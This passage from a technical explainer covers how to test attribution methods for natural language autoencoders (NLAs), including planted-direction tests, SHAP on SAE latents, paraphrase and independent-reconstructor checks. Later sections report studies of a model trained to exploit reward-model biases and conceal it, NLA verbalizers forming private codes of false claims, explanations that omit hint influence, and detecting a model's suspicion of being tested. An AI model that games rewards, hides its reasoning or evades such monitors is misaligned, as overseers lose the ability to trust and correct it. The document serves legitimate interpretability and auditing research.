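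Changing how words are removed can also change which method scores higher. Delaunay removed the top-ranked 1 to 50 per cent of words and averaged the drops in probability. On the emergency notes, LIME scored 0.464 and KernelSHAP 0.453 when the words were deleted. When they were replaced with a mask placeholder, KernelSHAP scored 0.426 and LIME 0.406. On the sentence pairs, switching from deletion to masking reduced KernelSHAP's lead over random order from 0.46 to 0.29. This was partly because masking even randomly chosen words lowered the probability more than deleting them did, since most of these models had never encountered the placeholder in training.

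Differences of one or two hundredths between methods therefore mean little, but the lead over random order held under both kinds of removal. For a verbalizer, we can compute the ranking with a zero baseline and draw the curves with an average or resampled baseline. We can also change the measurement by removing the top components, having the verbalizer write a new explanation, and asking a judge whether it still makes the claim. Both changes matter because Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that rankings generally did best under the scoring rule that produced them.

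### Planting a known answer

We can use curves to compare rankings, but they don't show which parts were responsible. In a planted test, we know the answer because we put it there. Delaunay gave decision models an extra rule, such as classifying a note as urgent if it contained the code word "saffron". The notes described minor complaints, so an urgent classification had to come from the code word. Some rules accepted either of two words or any of three, and others required two words together.

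Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in about 85 to 96 per cent of cases, while the smallest model hardly ever did. Delaunay tested attributions only where the model had followed the rule. Without this check, a method could be marked wrong for not identifying something that had no effect. The table shows the fraction of top-ranked words that were code words.

| Rule | Single deletion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
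| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Single deletion fails when one code word can replace another, as the two Korean latents can in our example. The problem is worse when a word's probability is close to 1. If the probability falls from 0.989 to 0.943, the log-odds, log p/(1 − p), fall from 4.5 to 2.8, but the log-probability, which we use to score explanations, falls by only 0.05. Deleting a latent can therefore remove much of the support for a very predictable word and still give that latent a negligible score.

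Delaunay found that using log-odds as the score hardly changed the ranking of single words. It raised the success rate for identifying interchangeable pairs from 0.88 to 0.98, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.91 for pairs in which both words were necessary, because very small probabilities made the log-odds noisy. We could compute both scores for a verbalizer from the same runs and look for latents whose importance differs greatly between them.

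### A planted direction in an NLA

For an NLA, we can plant a topic in the activation itself:

1. Choose a topic that the source text doesn't mention, such as volcanoes. Find its direction u, for example from the average difference between activations for texts about volcanoes and for other texts.
2. Add the direction to the activation: h′ = h + β‖h‖u, where u has length 1.
3. Have the verbalizer explain h′, and find the segment that mentions volcanoes.
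4. Compute the attribution matrix with the planted vector as one of the components.

The explorer *NLA v3* suggests starting with β at about 0.3, the strength at which added traits typically appeared in its explanations. If no segment mentions volcanoes, the test is invalid and must be repeated with a larger β.

Suppose that removing the planted vector lowers the log-probability of the volcano sentence by 6.0 and that of every other sentence by less than 0.5, and that removing any other component lowers the volcano sentence's log-probability by at most 1.0. The attribution passes both ways, since the planted vector has its largest score on the volcano sentence and no other component scores higher on that sentence. If removing the vector also lowered the log-probability of a sentence about Korea by 5.0, the method would have detected that something large was removed, but it wouldn't have linked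 the vector to a particular sentence.

The choice of baseline can make half of this test trivial. If the baseline is the activation from before we planted the component, only that component differs, so it must receive all the credit for every sentence. We can still test which sentence it affects most, but not whether the method would choose it over other components. Using a zero or average baseline for all components lets us test both.

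Giving the planted vector its own row also makes the task easier. In a harder version, we run the SAE on h′, use only its latents as components, and check whether the volcano sentence's credit goes to the latents whose weights rose. This tests the SAE along with the attribution method. If the test passes with the planted vector but fails with SAE latents, the dictionary probably has no good direction for volcanoes.

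The planted topic must be one that the verbalizer rarely mentions otherwise. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked this for models with secret words by counting how often each word appeared in descriptions of models that concealed a different one. Such false positives were rare except for "book" and "song". With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the sets of descriptions for models with another secret. If the topic of books were planted in that model, a sentence about books would therefore be weak evidence that the planted topic caused it.

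These models with secrets can also serve as planted tests. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used twelve of them, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The planted component could be the difference between the altered and original models' activations at the same token. The attribution passes if removing this component lowers the probability of the sentence that names the hidden word much more than it lowers the probability of the other sentences. Because the altered model produced this difference itself, the resulting activation may be more natural than one with a vector added by hand.

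### A control of the same size

A planted direction may get a high score because it is large. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, showed a similar problem with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some models on data where a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs. For other models, the watermark either appeared on half the photographs of each animal, so it gave no information, or was absent. The first group learned to use the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

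Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark whether or not a model had learned to use it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance they gave that area, while its role in training explained at most 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter that doesn't use the model produced similar pictures. If the test had included only models that had learned to use the watermark, the methods would have appeared to work.

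These five methods use gradients or pass credit backwards through the network, so methods that remove components may be less vulnerable. In an NLA, however, adding or removing any long vector changes the size of everything else because the activation is rescaled. The planted test therefore needs a control, which is a second direction of the same length that the explanation doesn't mention. If the control gets nearly as much credit for the volcano sentence as the volcano direction does, the score reflects length.

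### SHAP scores for SAE latents

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed compared Shapley scores for SAE latents with the effects of changing those latents. They used GPT-2 small and an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 7. They trained classifiers on the latents to tell positive from negative film reviews, then scored each latent's contribution to a classifier's output with SHAP, the family of Shapley estimates that includes KernelSHAP, and with two gradient methods. Finally, they altered single latents inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

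For a classifier with one hidden layer, the attribution methods agreed with each other moderately to strongly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects of interventions. Across 116 latents, the size of the SHAP score had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effect, and SHAP predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. Two attribution methods can therefore agree with each other and both be wrong about the model.

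The next test used 100 minimal pairs, each consisting of two sentences that differed by one known edit. Some edits deleted the only word that expressed sentiment, and others added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence. The test measured whether the scores ranked the latents that had changed above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scores for the individual sentence reached 0.792 for additions but only 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. The correlations between scores and the effects of removing latents were 0.536 for additions and 0.254 for deletions.

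GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion pairs and 70 per cent of the addition pairs, so the deletions did affect the model despite the poor result for them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many latents slightly, each by too little to detect. Another possible reason is that a latent that responded to the deleted word is no longer active in the edited sentence, so it contributes little there. Both explanations suggest testing an NLA by adding a topic rather than by removing one and checking whether the scores show what is missing.

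The study's results are less discouraging for occlusion on a verbalizer than they appear. The SHAP scores explained the classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, and the two may depend on different latents. Occlusion on a verbalizer intervenes on the same model we want to explain. But anyone who trains a probe on SAE latents and uses its attributions to explain a verbalizer's sentences would face the study's mismatch.

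Two of the study's controls apply directly to an attribution matrix. The first is the choice of comparison latents, since picking those with the highest average SHAP scores would have forced the result towards 0. The second is excluding inactive latents, which can make a method look better than it is. With them included, scores for individual sentences predicted the size of effects much better than scores averaged over all sentences, with correlations of 0.41 and −0.27 respectively for the linear classifier. Much of this gap came from latents that weren't active in the sentence and so had no effect when removed. Among active latents, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A correlation between attribution scores and measured effects should therefore include only the latents active in the activation under study.

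### Repeating the attribution

An attribution can change when we repeat it with a different sampled explanation, baseline or random seed, and each kind of change means something different.

Differences between seeds are sampling error, and more samples reduce them. Delaunay compared KernelSHAP's rankings from smaller numbers of combinations with its ranking from 1,024. The average rank correlation was 0.67 with 128 combinations, 0.79 with 256 and 0.84 with 512. With 512, about 84 per cent of the words in the top fifth were the same as with 1,024. These figures come from only ten inputs, and the ranking from 1,024 combinations also contains error. We can check our own attributions for sampling error by splitting the sampled orders into two halves and comparing the matrices they produce.

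Chance also affects which components are tested. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated part of their study with ten random draws of 20 latents, and no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. So a correlation from one set of 20 latents, or from one activation, is weak evidence.

Attributions can legitimately differ between baselines, because replacing a latent with zero measures the effect of its whole activation, while replacing it with its average measures only the effect of its deviation from that average. But if a latent makes a sentence more probable under one baseline and less probable under the other, we should name the baseline whenever we describe the link between them.

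We sample five or ten explanations from the same activation, match their segments by topic, and repeat the attribution on each explanation. Suppose one latent scores 5.0, 4.6, 5.3, 4.9 and 5.2 for the sentence about Korea, while another scores 3.0, 0.1, 0.2, 2.8 and 0.0. The first latent's effect on the sentence is stable. The second latent's average is 1.2, which isn't close to any of its five scores. It might matter only when the sentence mentions a university, which we could check by reading the five sentences.

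To interpret small scores, we also need to know how much they vary when there is no link. Dingeto estimated this for claims in explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, using edits that should carry no information. In 95 per cent of cases, the reconstruction score changed by no more than 0.017, so the study's lowest threshold for an important claim, 0.02, was just above the noise. We can get a similar threshold for removals from the activation by removing small random directions and recording how much each segment's score changes.

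### Whether the reconstructor responds to meaning

Scores from the text side need a further test, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. They could develop conventions that another reader wouldn't understand, such as using a certain phrase or order of points to signal something unrelated to its meaning. Deleting the phrase would then harm the reconstruction, and we would wrongly attribute the effect to the phrase's meaning.

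Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such conventions by rewriting explanations in ways that preserve meaning. Shuffling their points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. FVE fell substantially when they removed contradictory claims to make an explanation coherent, or compressed it to two or three sentences. Both of these rewrites remove information, so the larger drops don't show that the text contained a hidden signal.

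Dingeto found a similar pattern for the Qwen NLA. Replacing words with synonyms kept 83 per cent of the reconstruction score, slightly less than paraphrasing did, while shuffling all the words kept only 37 per cent. Word order carries meaning, whereas the order of separate points usually doesn't, so the drop from shuffling words isn't a failure. Style may also matter. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the source text instead of an explanation, the score was 0.27 rather than 0.84. A rewrite should therefore keep the usual form of an explanation, because otherwise a drop in score may only reflect an unfamiliar kind of text.

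These tests cover whole explanations, but we can apply them to single segments. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers FVE by 0.10. If a paraphrase of the sentence lowers it by 0.01, nearly all the credit belongs to the meaning. If the paraphrase lowers it by 0.08, most of the credit belongs to the wording, and we shouldn't read the sentence's links as links to its topic. The change in the reconstructed vector, Δⱼ, should also point in nearly the same direction when we compute it from the paraphrase.

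### An independent reconstructor

Paraphrasing can't detect every private convention. If a verbalizer outputs "mirror" whenever the activation represents a compass, the reconstructor may learn to interpret any word for a mirror as a compass. The convention would then still work after the explanation was paraphrased or translated.

Dingeto found codes made of false statements in a setting where the truth was known. A small language model was trained on 120,000 templated stories. Each story gave a person's name, a place and an object before the token whose activation the NLA explained, and an activity and an ending after it. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror and would go on to paint, yet the explanation's reconstruction score was 0.94.

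Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14, while replacing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The activation couldn't have contained the activity, because the story hadn't mentioned it yet. In a table of deletion scores for this explanation, most of the credit would go to the false words.

To find out whether this was a private code, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never received the first verbalizer's explanations, and repeated the test claim by claim. In the affected positions, such as the place or the object, 53 to 89 per cent of the claims mattered for the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, compared with 8 to 23 per cent with the independent one. True claims still mattered with the independent reconstructor, so it wasn't simply worse at the task. All five NLAs trained in the standard way developed such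 codes.

Dingeto also trained versions of the story model so that a simple probe could always recover the chosen facts from their activations. Explanations from the NLAs for those models contained the correct facts, and the NLAs developed no codes. Their overall scores differed by about 0.003 between the two reconstructors, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 for the standard NLAs.

This evidence comes from a small model and artificial stories, so we don't know how common such codes are in released NLAs. To check a released NLA, we could train a new reconstructor on Claude's summaries alone, or on explanations from a separately trained verbalizer for the same model and layer. A reconstructor trained on the summaries would probably reach a lower FVE, so we should compare segment rankings instead of raw losses. If a sentence is among the most important for the original reconstructor but barely helps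 the new one, its column in the matrix describes a convention between the verbalizer and the original reconstructor, and its words are a poor guide to the activation.

### The minimum to report

With few cases, all these tests give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If an attribution credits the right sentence in 18 of 20 planted tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The chance rate should appear next to the result, since guessing among three paragraphs succeeds a third of the time.

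Ranked deletion and insertion curves take 294 runs for 50 components and three paragraphs. Repeating them with a second kind of removal brings the total to 588, still fewer than the 982 runs for the Shapley values. The planted tests take more computation because each one needs a new explanation and a new matrix, but a few dozen are enough for a whole study. The table lists the smallest set of results a reader needs to judge an attribution matrix.

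| Test | What to report | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion and insertion curves | Average heights for the ranked order, random orders and order of size, under two kinds of removal | The ranked order is no better than random order or order of size |
| Planted direction | How often the right segment gets the most credit, and the scores of an unrelated direction of the same length | The unrelated direction gets similar credit |
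| Repetition | Rank correlations between two halves of the sampled orders, two baselines and at least five explanations | The strongest links change |
| No-activation control | Each segment's log-probability with and without the activation | The segment is as probable without it |
| Paraphrase, for scores from the text side | The loss from paraphrasing each important segment next to the loss from deleting it | The two losses are similar |
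| Independent reconstructor, for scores from the text side | The ranking of segments under both reconstructors | An important segment loses its importance |

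## What an attribution does and does not show about the explanation

An attribution can pass all of these tests and still leave the reader unsure what to believe about the explanation. Suppose it links a latent for American universities to the words "at Loyola" in the explanation of the Korean announcement. Anyone who wants to act on the explanation has three separate questions:

- **Origin:** did this component cause the verbalizer to write this segment?
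- **Truth:** is the segment true of the activation?
- **Use:** does the target model use this component to produce its output?

Removing components from the activation shows which ones a word in the explanation depends on, but not whether the explanation's claim is true or whether the target model uses those components. Suppose that removing the universities latent lowers the log-probability of "Loyola" from −4.0 to −8.0. The word depends on the latent. But the passage is about Cornell, and if the latent responds to American universities in general and nothing else in the activation indicates Loyola, the claim is false of both the activation and the text. We can also subtract the latent inside the target model and let the model continue the passage. If the next words are just as probable as before, the model wasn't using the latent to predict them.

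Truth is the hardest of the three to test, because we have no list of what an activation contains. Most studies instead check claims against the source text, which can differ from what the activation contains. If the target model had mistaken Cornell for Loyola, the claim about Loyola would be false of the text but true of the activation. A verbalizer can also correctly guess a fact that the activation doesn't contain.

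A linear probe can test the activation directly, but only for properties chosen in advance. Dingeto trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, to keep certain words recoverable from its activations. A separately trained probe then ranked true claims about those words above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model without this training. Dingeto also edited explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The edits removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that the false claims would have caused, but the probe still detected them almost as well as before.

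### How often the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 against the source text and sorted them by specificity into themes, entities and details. For a passage on Korean history, a theme claim is that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity claim is that it names a king called Jungjong, and a detail claim is an alleged quotation. Theme claims were right most often. The experimenters who planted the sentence about Carthage in their NLA's training data give the rates as 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for entities and 24 per cent for details.

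Even themes were wrong about a third of the time. In a phrase like "Korean Club at Loyola", the theme is probably right but the name is probably wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across tokens were more often correct. They generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, then counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. The pattern may partly reflect specificity, since a general theme is easier to repeat than a specific detail such as an invented name. Repeated claims can also be wrong, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and can lead to the same mistake.

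We can repeat the attribution matrix at several neighbouring tokens to check which claims recur and whether they depend on the same latent each time. Suppose a claim about Korea appears at eight of ten tokens and depends on the same latent each time, while the university is Loyola at one token, Northwestern at another and missing from the rest. The universities latent may have a high score for both names. The changing names suggest that the latent supplies the idea of a university and the verbalizer fills in the specific name.

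The openly released NLAs make more unsupported claims than these rates suggest. Lek and colleagues (September 2026) found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims from four released NLAs contradicted the source text or had no support in it. They used a different judge and different texts, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the models.

They also retrained NLAs for three models and tracked the explanations during training. An index combining the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while their Claude NLAs trained. Better reconstruction didn't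 make the claims more accurate in either study.

Changing the reward helps somewhat. Flow-NLA, the version whose reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, made fewer unsupported claims than the standard method on all three models. A judge that received only the explanation could still answer questions about the source text about equally well:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Judge's accuracy, standard NLA | Judge's accuracy, Flow-NLA |
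| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Most claims were still unsupported, but the explanations lost almost no useful information when the number of false claims fell. Many of the false claims were apparently unnecessary for readers.

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) penalised false claims directly. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they trained their NLAs for another 50 steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 also scored each explanation's accuracy. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLAs became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the target model's activations.

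Applying a similar penalty throughout training made the explanations vague. The explanation for the Korean announcement no longer mentioned Loyola and instead described a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". Vague explanations like this are less likely to be false but also less useful, so a low rate of false claims is a good sign only if the explanations are still specific.

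### NLAs trained on false descriptions

The Carthage experimenters ran a more extreme test of whether reconstruction requires true statements. They asked Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but entirely false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on these descriptions, then trained it with the usual reinforcement learning.

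The false descriptions were a handicap at first. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary descriptions. By the end of training, the gap had nearly closed:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

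Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 texts that weren't in the training data. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the source text, and partly true claims received partial credit.

The FVE may be high partly because Claude almost always quoted the final word correctly, even when everything else was false. For example, the textile text ended in "wheat", and Claude's otherwise false account said so. The experimenters therefore trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each ordinary description, which covers the final token. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, so information about the end of the text is enough for most of the reconstruction.

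The other possible reason is that Claude tended to invent similar things about similar texts, which would let a reconstructor learn what each kind of false claim indicates. Suppose texts about textile workshops usually lead to false claims about fishing villages. Removing a latent for textiles would then make the sentence about fishing villages less probable, and deleting that sentence would remove the textile direction from the reconstruction. The attribution matrix would contain a real, strong link in both directions, but the reader would still learn nothing true about the text from the sentence itself.

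### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argue that this weakness comes from the test itself. A sentence that identifies an activation is enough to reconstruct it, even if the sentence doesn't describe what the activation does.

One example is an explanation with two clauses. The first states that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second does not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, may also hardly change the score. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, the attribution credits it for moving the vector closer to the original, whether or not the model is softening anything.

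They call the first clause identifying and the second characterizing. Readers usually care more about characterizing clauses, because those appear to explain the model's behaviour. All the claims in the deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were about the source text, so none were characterizing.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a related result, that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will draw the right conclusions. Suppose we swap the words "Korean" and "Japanese" in everything the verbalizer writes, and swap them back just before the text reaches the reconstructor. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a reader would now conclude that the university has a Japanese programme rather than a Korean one.

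The same argument applies to attribution, because each swapped sentence is exactly as probable as the original was, with or without any given latent. Deleting the swapped sentence also changes the reconstruction by as much as deleting the original did. The attribution matrix is therefore the same as before the swap, whether we compute it with occlusion or Shapley values. It correctly links the latent for Korean topics to a sentence about Japan, so an attribution can be completely faithful even when every word it explains is wrong.

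### What readers can learn from the explanations

Outside readers learn a lot from NLA explanations, which they couldn't do if NLAs used words in such arbitrary ways. Using only explanations from the released NLAs, Lek and colleagues' judge correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about properties of the source text. It also picked out the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Most of the language must have roughly its ordinary meaning, as we'd expect from the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it.

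The explanations can also contain information that the target model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. The model was more accurate when given NLA explanations than when given the text, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

These results are evidence against a strong form of the identification argument, in which explanations are only labels. They don't refute the argument itself, because a judge can answer all of these questions from identifying clauses. A better test is whether explanations correctly describe why the model did something.

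Two experiments with hints suggest that NLA explanations often don't show whether a hint caused the model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked in the first 30 and a wrong option marked in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA explanation to decide whether the mark had misled the model or it would have been wrong anyway. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving. Changes to the NLA that raised most of its other scores didn't improve the judge's performance either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

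*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found such information in a similar task. Its prompts contained hints, such as a professor's opinion or a hidden grading rule. It compared cases where the hint had changed the model's answer with cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. A linear probe on the activation distinguished the two with scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and its topic, as we'd expect if identifying the activation is enough to earn the reward.

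Auditing has produced the best evidence that characterizing claims can be right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about the fictitious Oxford study. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the explanations described this as a known bias of reward models, which was a correct claim about why the model had added it.

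The source of the claim about reward models is less clear. Like the name of the study, it may have come from the verbalizer's own weights. Attribution would be valuable here. If the researchers replaced the activation with one from an unaltered model and the claim became much less probable, the activation would be at least partly responsible for it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They generated explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. For ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4 per cent. The share of flagged transcripts fell when they made the prompts more realistic. As expected, it also rose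 when they steered the model towards thoughts of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these explanations reflect something that differs between tests and ordinary use. They point out that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes, so the experiments don't show that the model believes it is being tested. That limit on the conclusion seems right to me, but an auditor can still use the measurement to find transcripts worth investigating before knowing exactly what the activation represents.

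Longer training doesn't reliably make explanations more useful for such work. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved maths problems and when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that information an auditor would want is gradually replaced by information that is more useful for reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting identifying clauses separately from characterizing clauses. We can do this in an attribution matrix by labelling the columns. We can check a column about the source text by reading the text, but checking a column about the model's reasons requires an experiment on the model.

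### Whether the target model uses the component

To test use, we intervene on the target model instead of the verbalizer. We run the model on the source text, subtract component i at the layer and token where we recorded the activation, and let the remaining layers continue:

Uᵢ = log p(y | h) − log p(y | h − aᵢdᵢ)

Here y is the text the target model originally wrote next, and both probabilities come from the target model. We don't rescale the activation this time, because the target model received it at its original length. As a control, we remove an unrelated direction of the same size. A score near zero shows only that this component wasn't necessary at this token, since another component or an earlier token may supply the same information.

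Replacing a component can be more informative than removing it. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment as their standard, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which matched a specific prediction about what the feature does.

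An NLA offers a way to do this by editing words, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed a couplet's rabbit rhyme to a mouse rhyme. In symbols, the change to the target model's activation is:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. At an α of 0.5 or more, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped using "rabbit". But the researchers describe the steering as successful only about half the time. Even at the best strengths, fewer than 80 per cent of the endings were "mouse" or "house", because some of the text became garbled.

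Completely replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning. A failed test may therefore mean that we chose the wrong layer.

The word "mouse" appeared in the edited explanation, so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the token at the end of the formula. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with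 a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

They conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to such an instruction whether or not the original activation contained a belief about rewards. On this reading, the experiment shows that activity at this point can influence which number the model chooses, but not what the original activation represented.

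Steering with Δ also doesn't show which component produces the effect, because Δ usually contains many. We can split Δ into the part along the latent of interest and the remainder, then add each part separately at its original size in Δ. Suppose Δ raises the share of odd answers from 2 to 60 per cent, the part along a latent for rewards raises it to 50 per cent, and the remainder raises it to 5 per cent. The reward latent would then account for most of the steering effect. If subtracting that latent from the original activation also makes even answers less common, we have evidence that the model was using it before we intervened.

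### Reading the patterns in a matrix

The table lists the conclusions we can draw from common patterns. "From the activation" means we removed the component and rescored the segment, and "from the text" means we deleted the segment and measured the change in the reconstruction.

| Pattern | What we can conclude | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High in both directions | The verbalizer's wording depends on the component, and the reconstructor recovers the component from that wording | Check the claim against the source text or a probe, and try an independent reconstructor. Then remove the component from the target model |
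| High only from the activation | The component affects the wording, but the reconstruction doesn't need this segment to recover it | Compute Shapley values for the segments, in case another one repeats the same content |
| High only from the text | The segment conveys the component to the reconstructor, but the verbalizer would probably write it without that component | Rescore the segment without the earlier text, and remove similar latents together |
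| Spread thinly over many components | No single component accounts for the segment | Group related latents, try a second SAE, and compare the scores with those of random directions |
| A segment near zero everywhere | We have found no component behind the segment | Run the verbalizer without the activation. If the segment is still as probable, treat it as a guess |
| A component near zero everywhere | We have found no sign of the component in this explanation | Test for it with a probe, look at other sampled explanations, and remove it from the target model |

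Even the strongest attribution pattern does not show whether the explanation is true or whether the model uses what it describes. The NLA trained on false descriptions could produce links that are high in both directions, and so could the private codes that Dingeto found.

The last row is the easiest to misread. A row of zeros may mean only that the explanation left a component out, and the model may still be using it. In the hint experiments, the activation contained evidence that the hint had changed the answer, but no explanation mentioned it. Dingeto found a similar gap in artificial texts about a marketplace. For some of the facts, a probe recovered the right answer from the activation 55 to 72 per cent of the time, while the explanations stated it correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. When a component matters for safety, we should therefore test it in the target model even if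 no sentence in the explanation depends on it.
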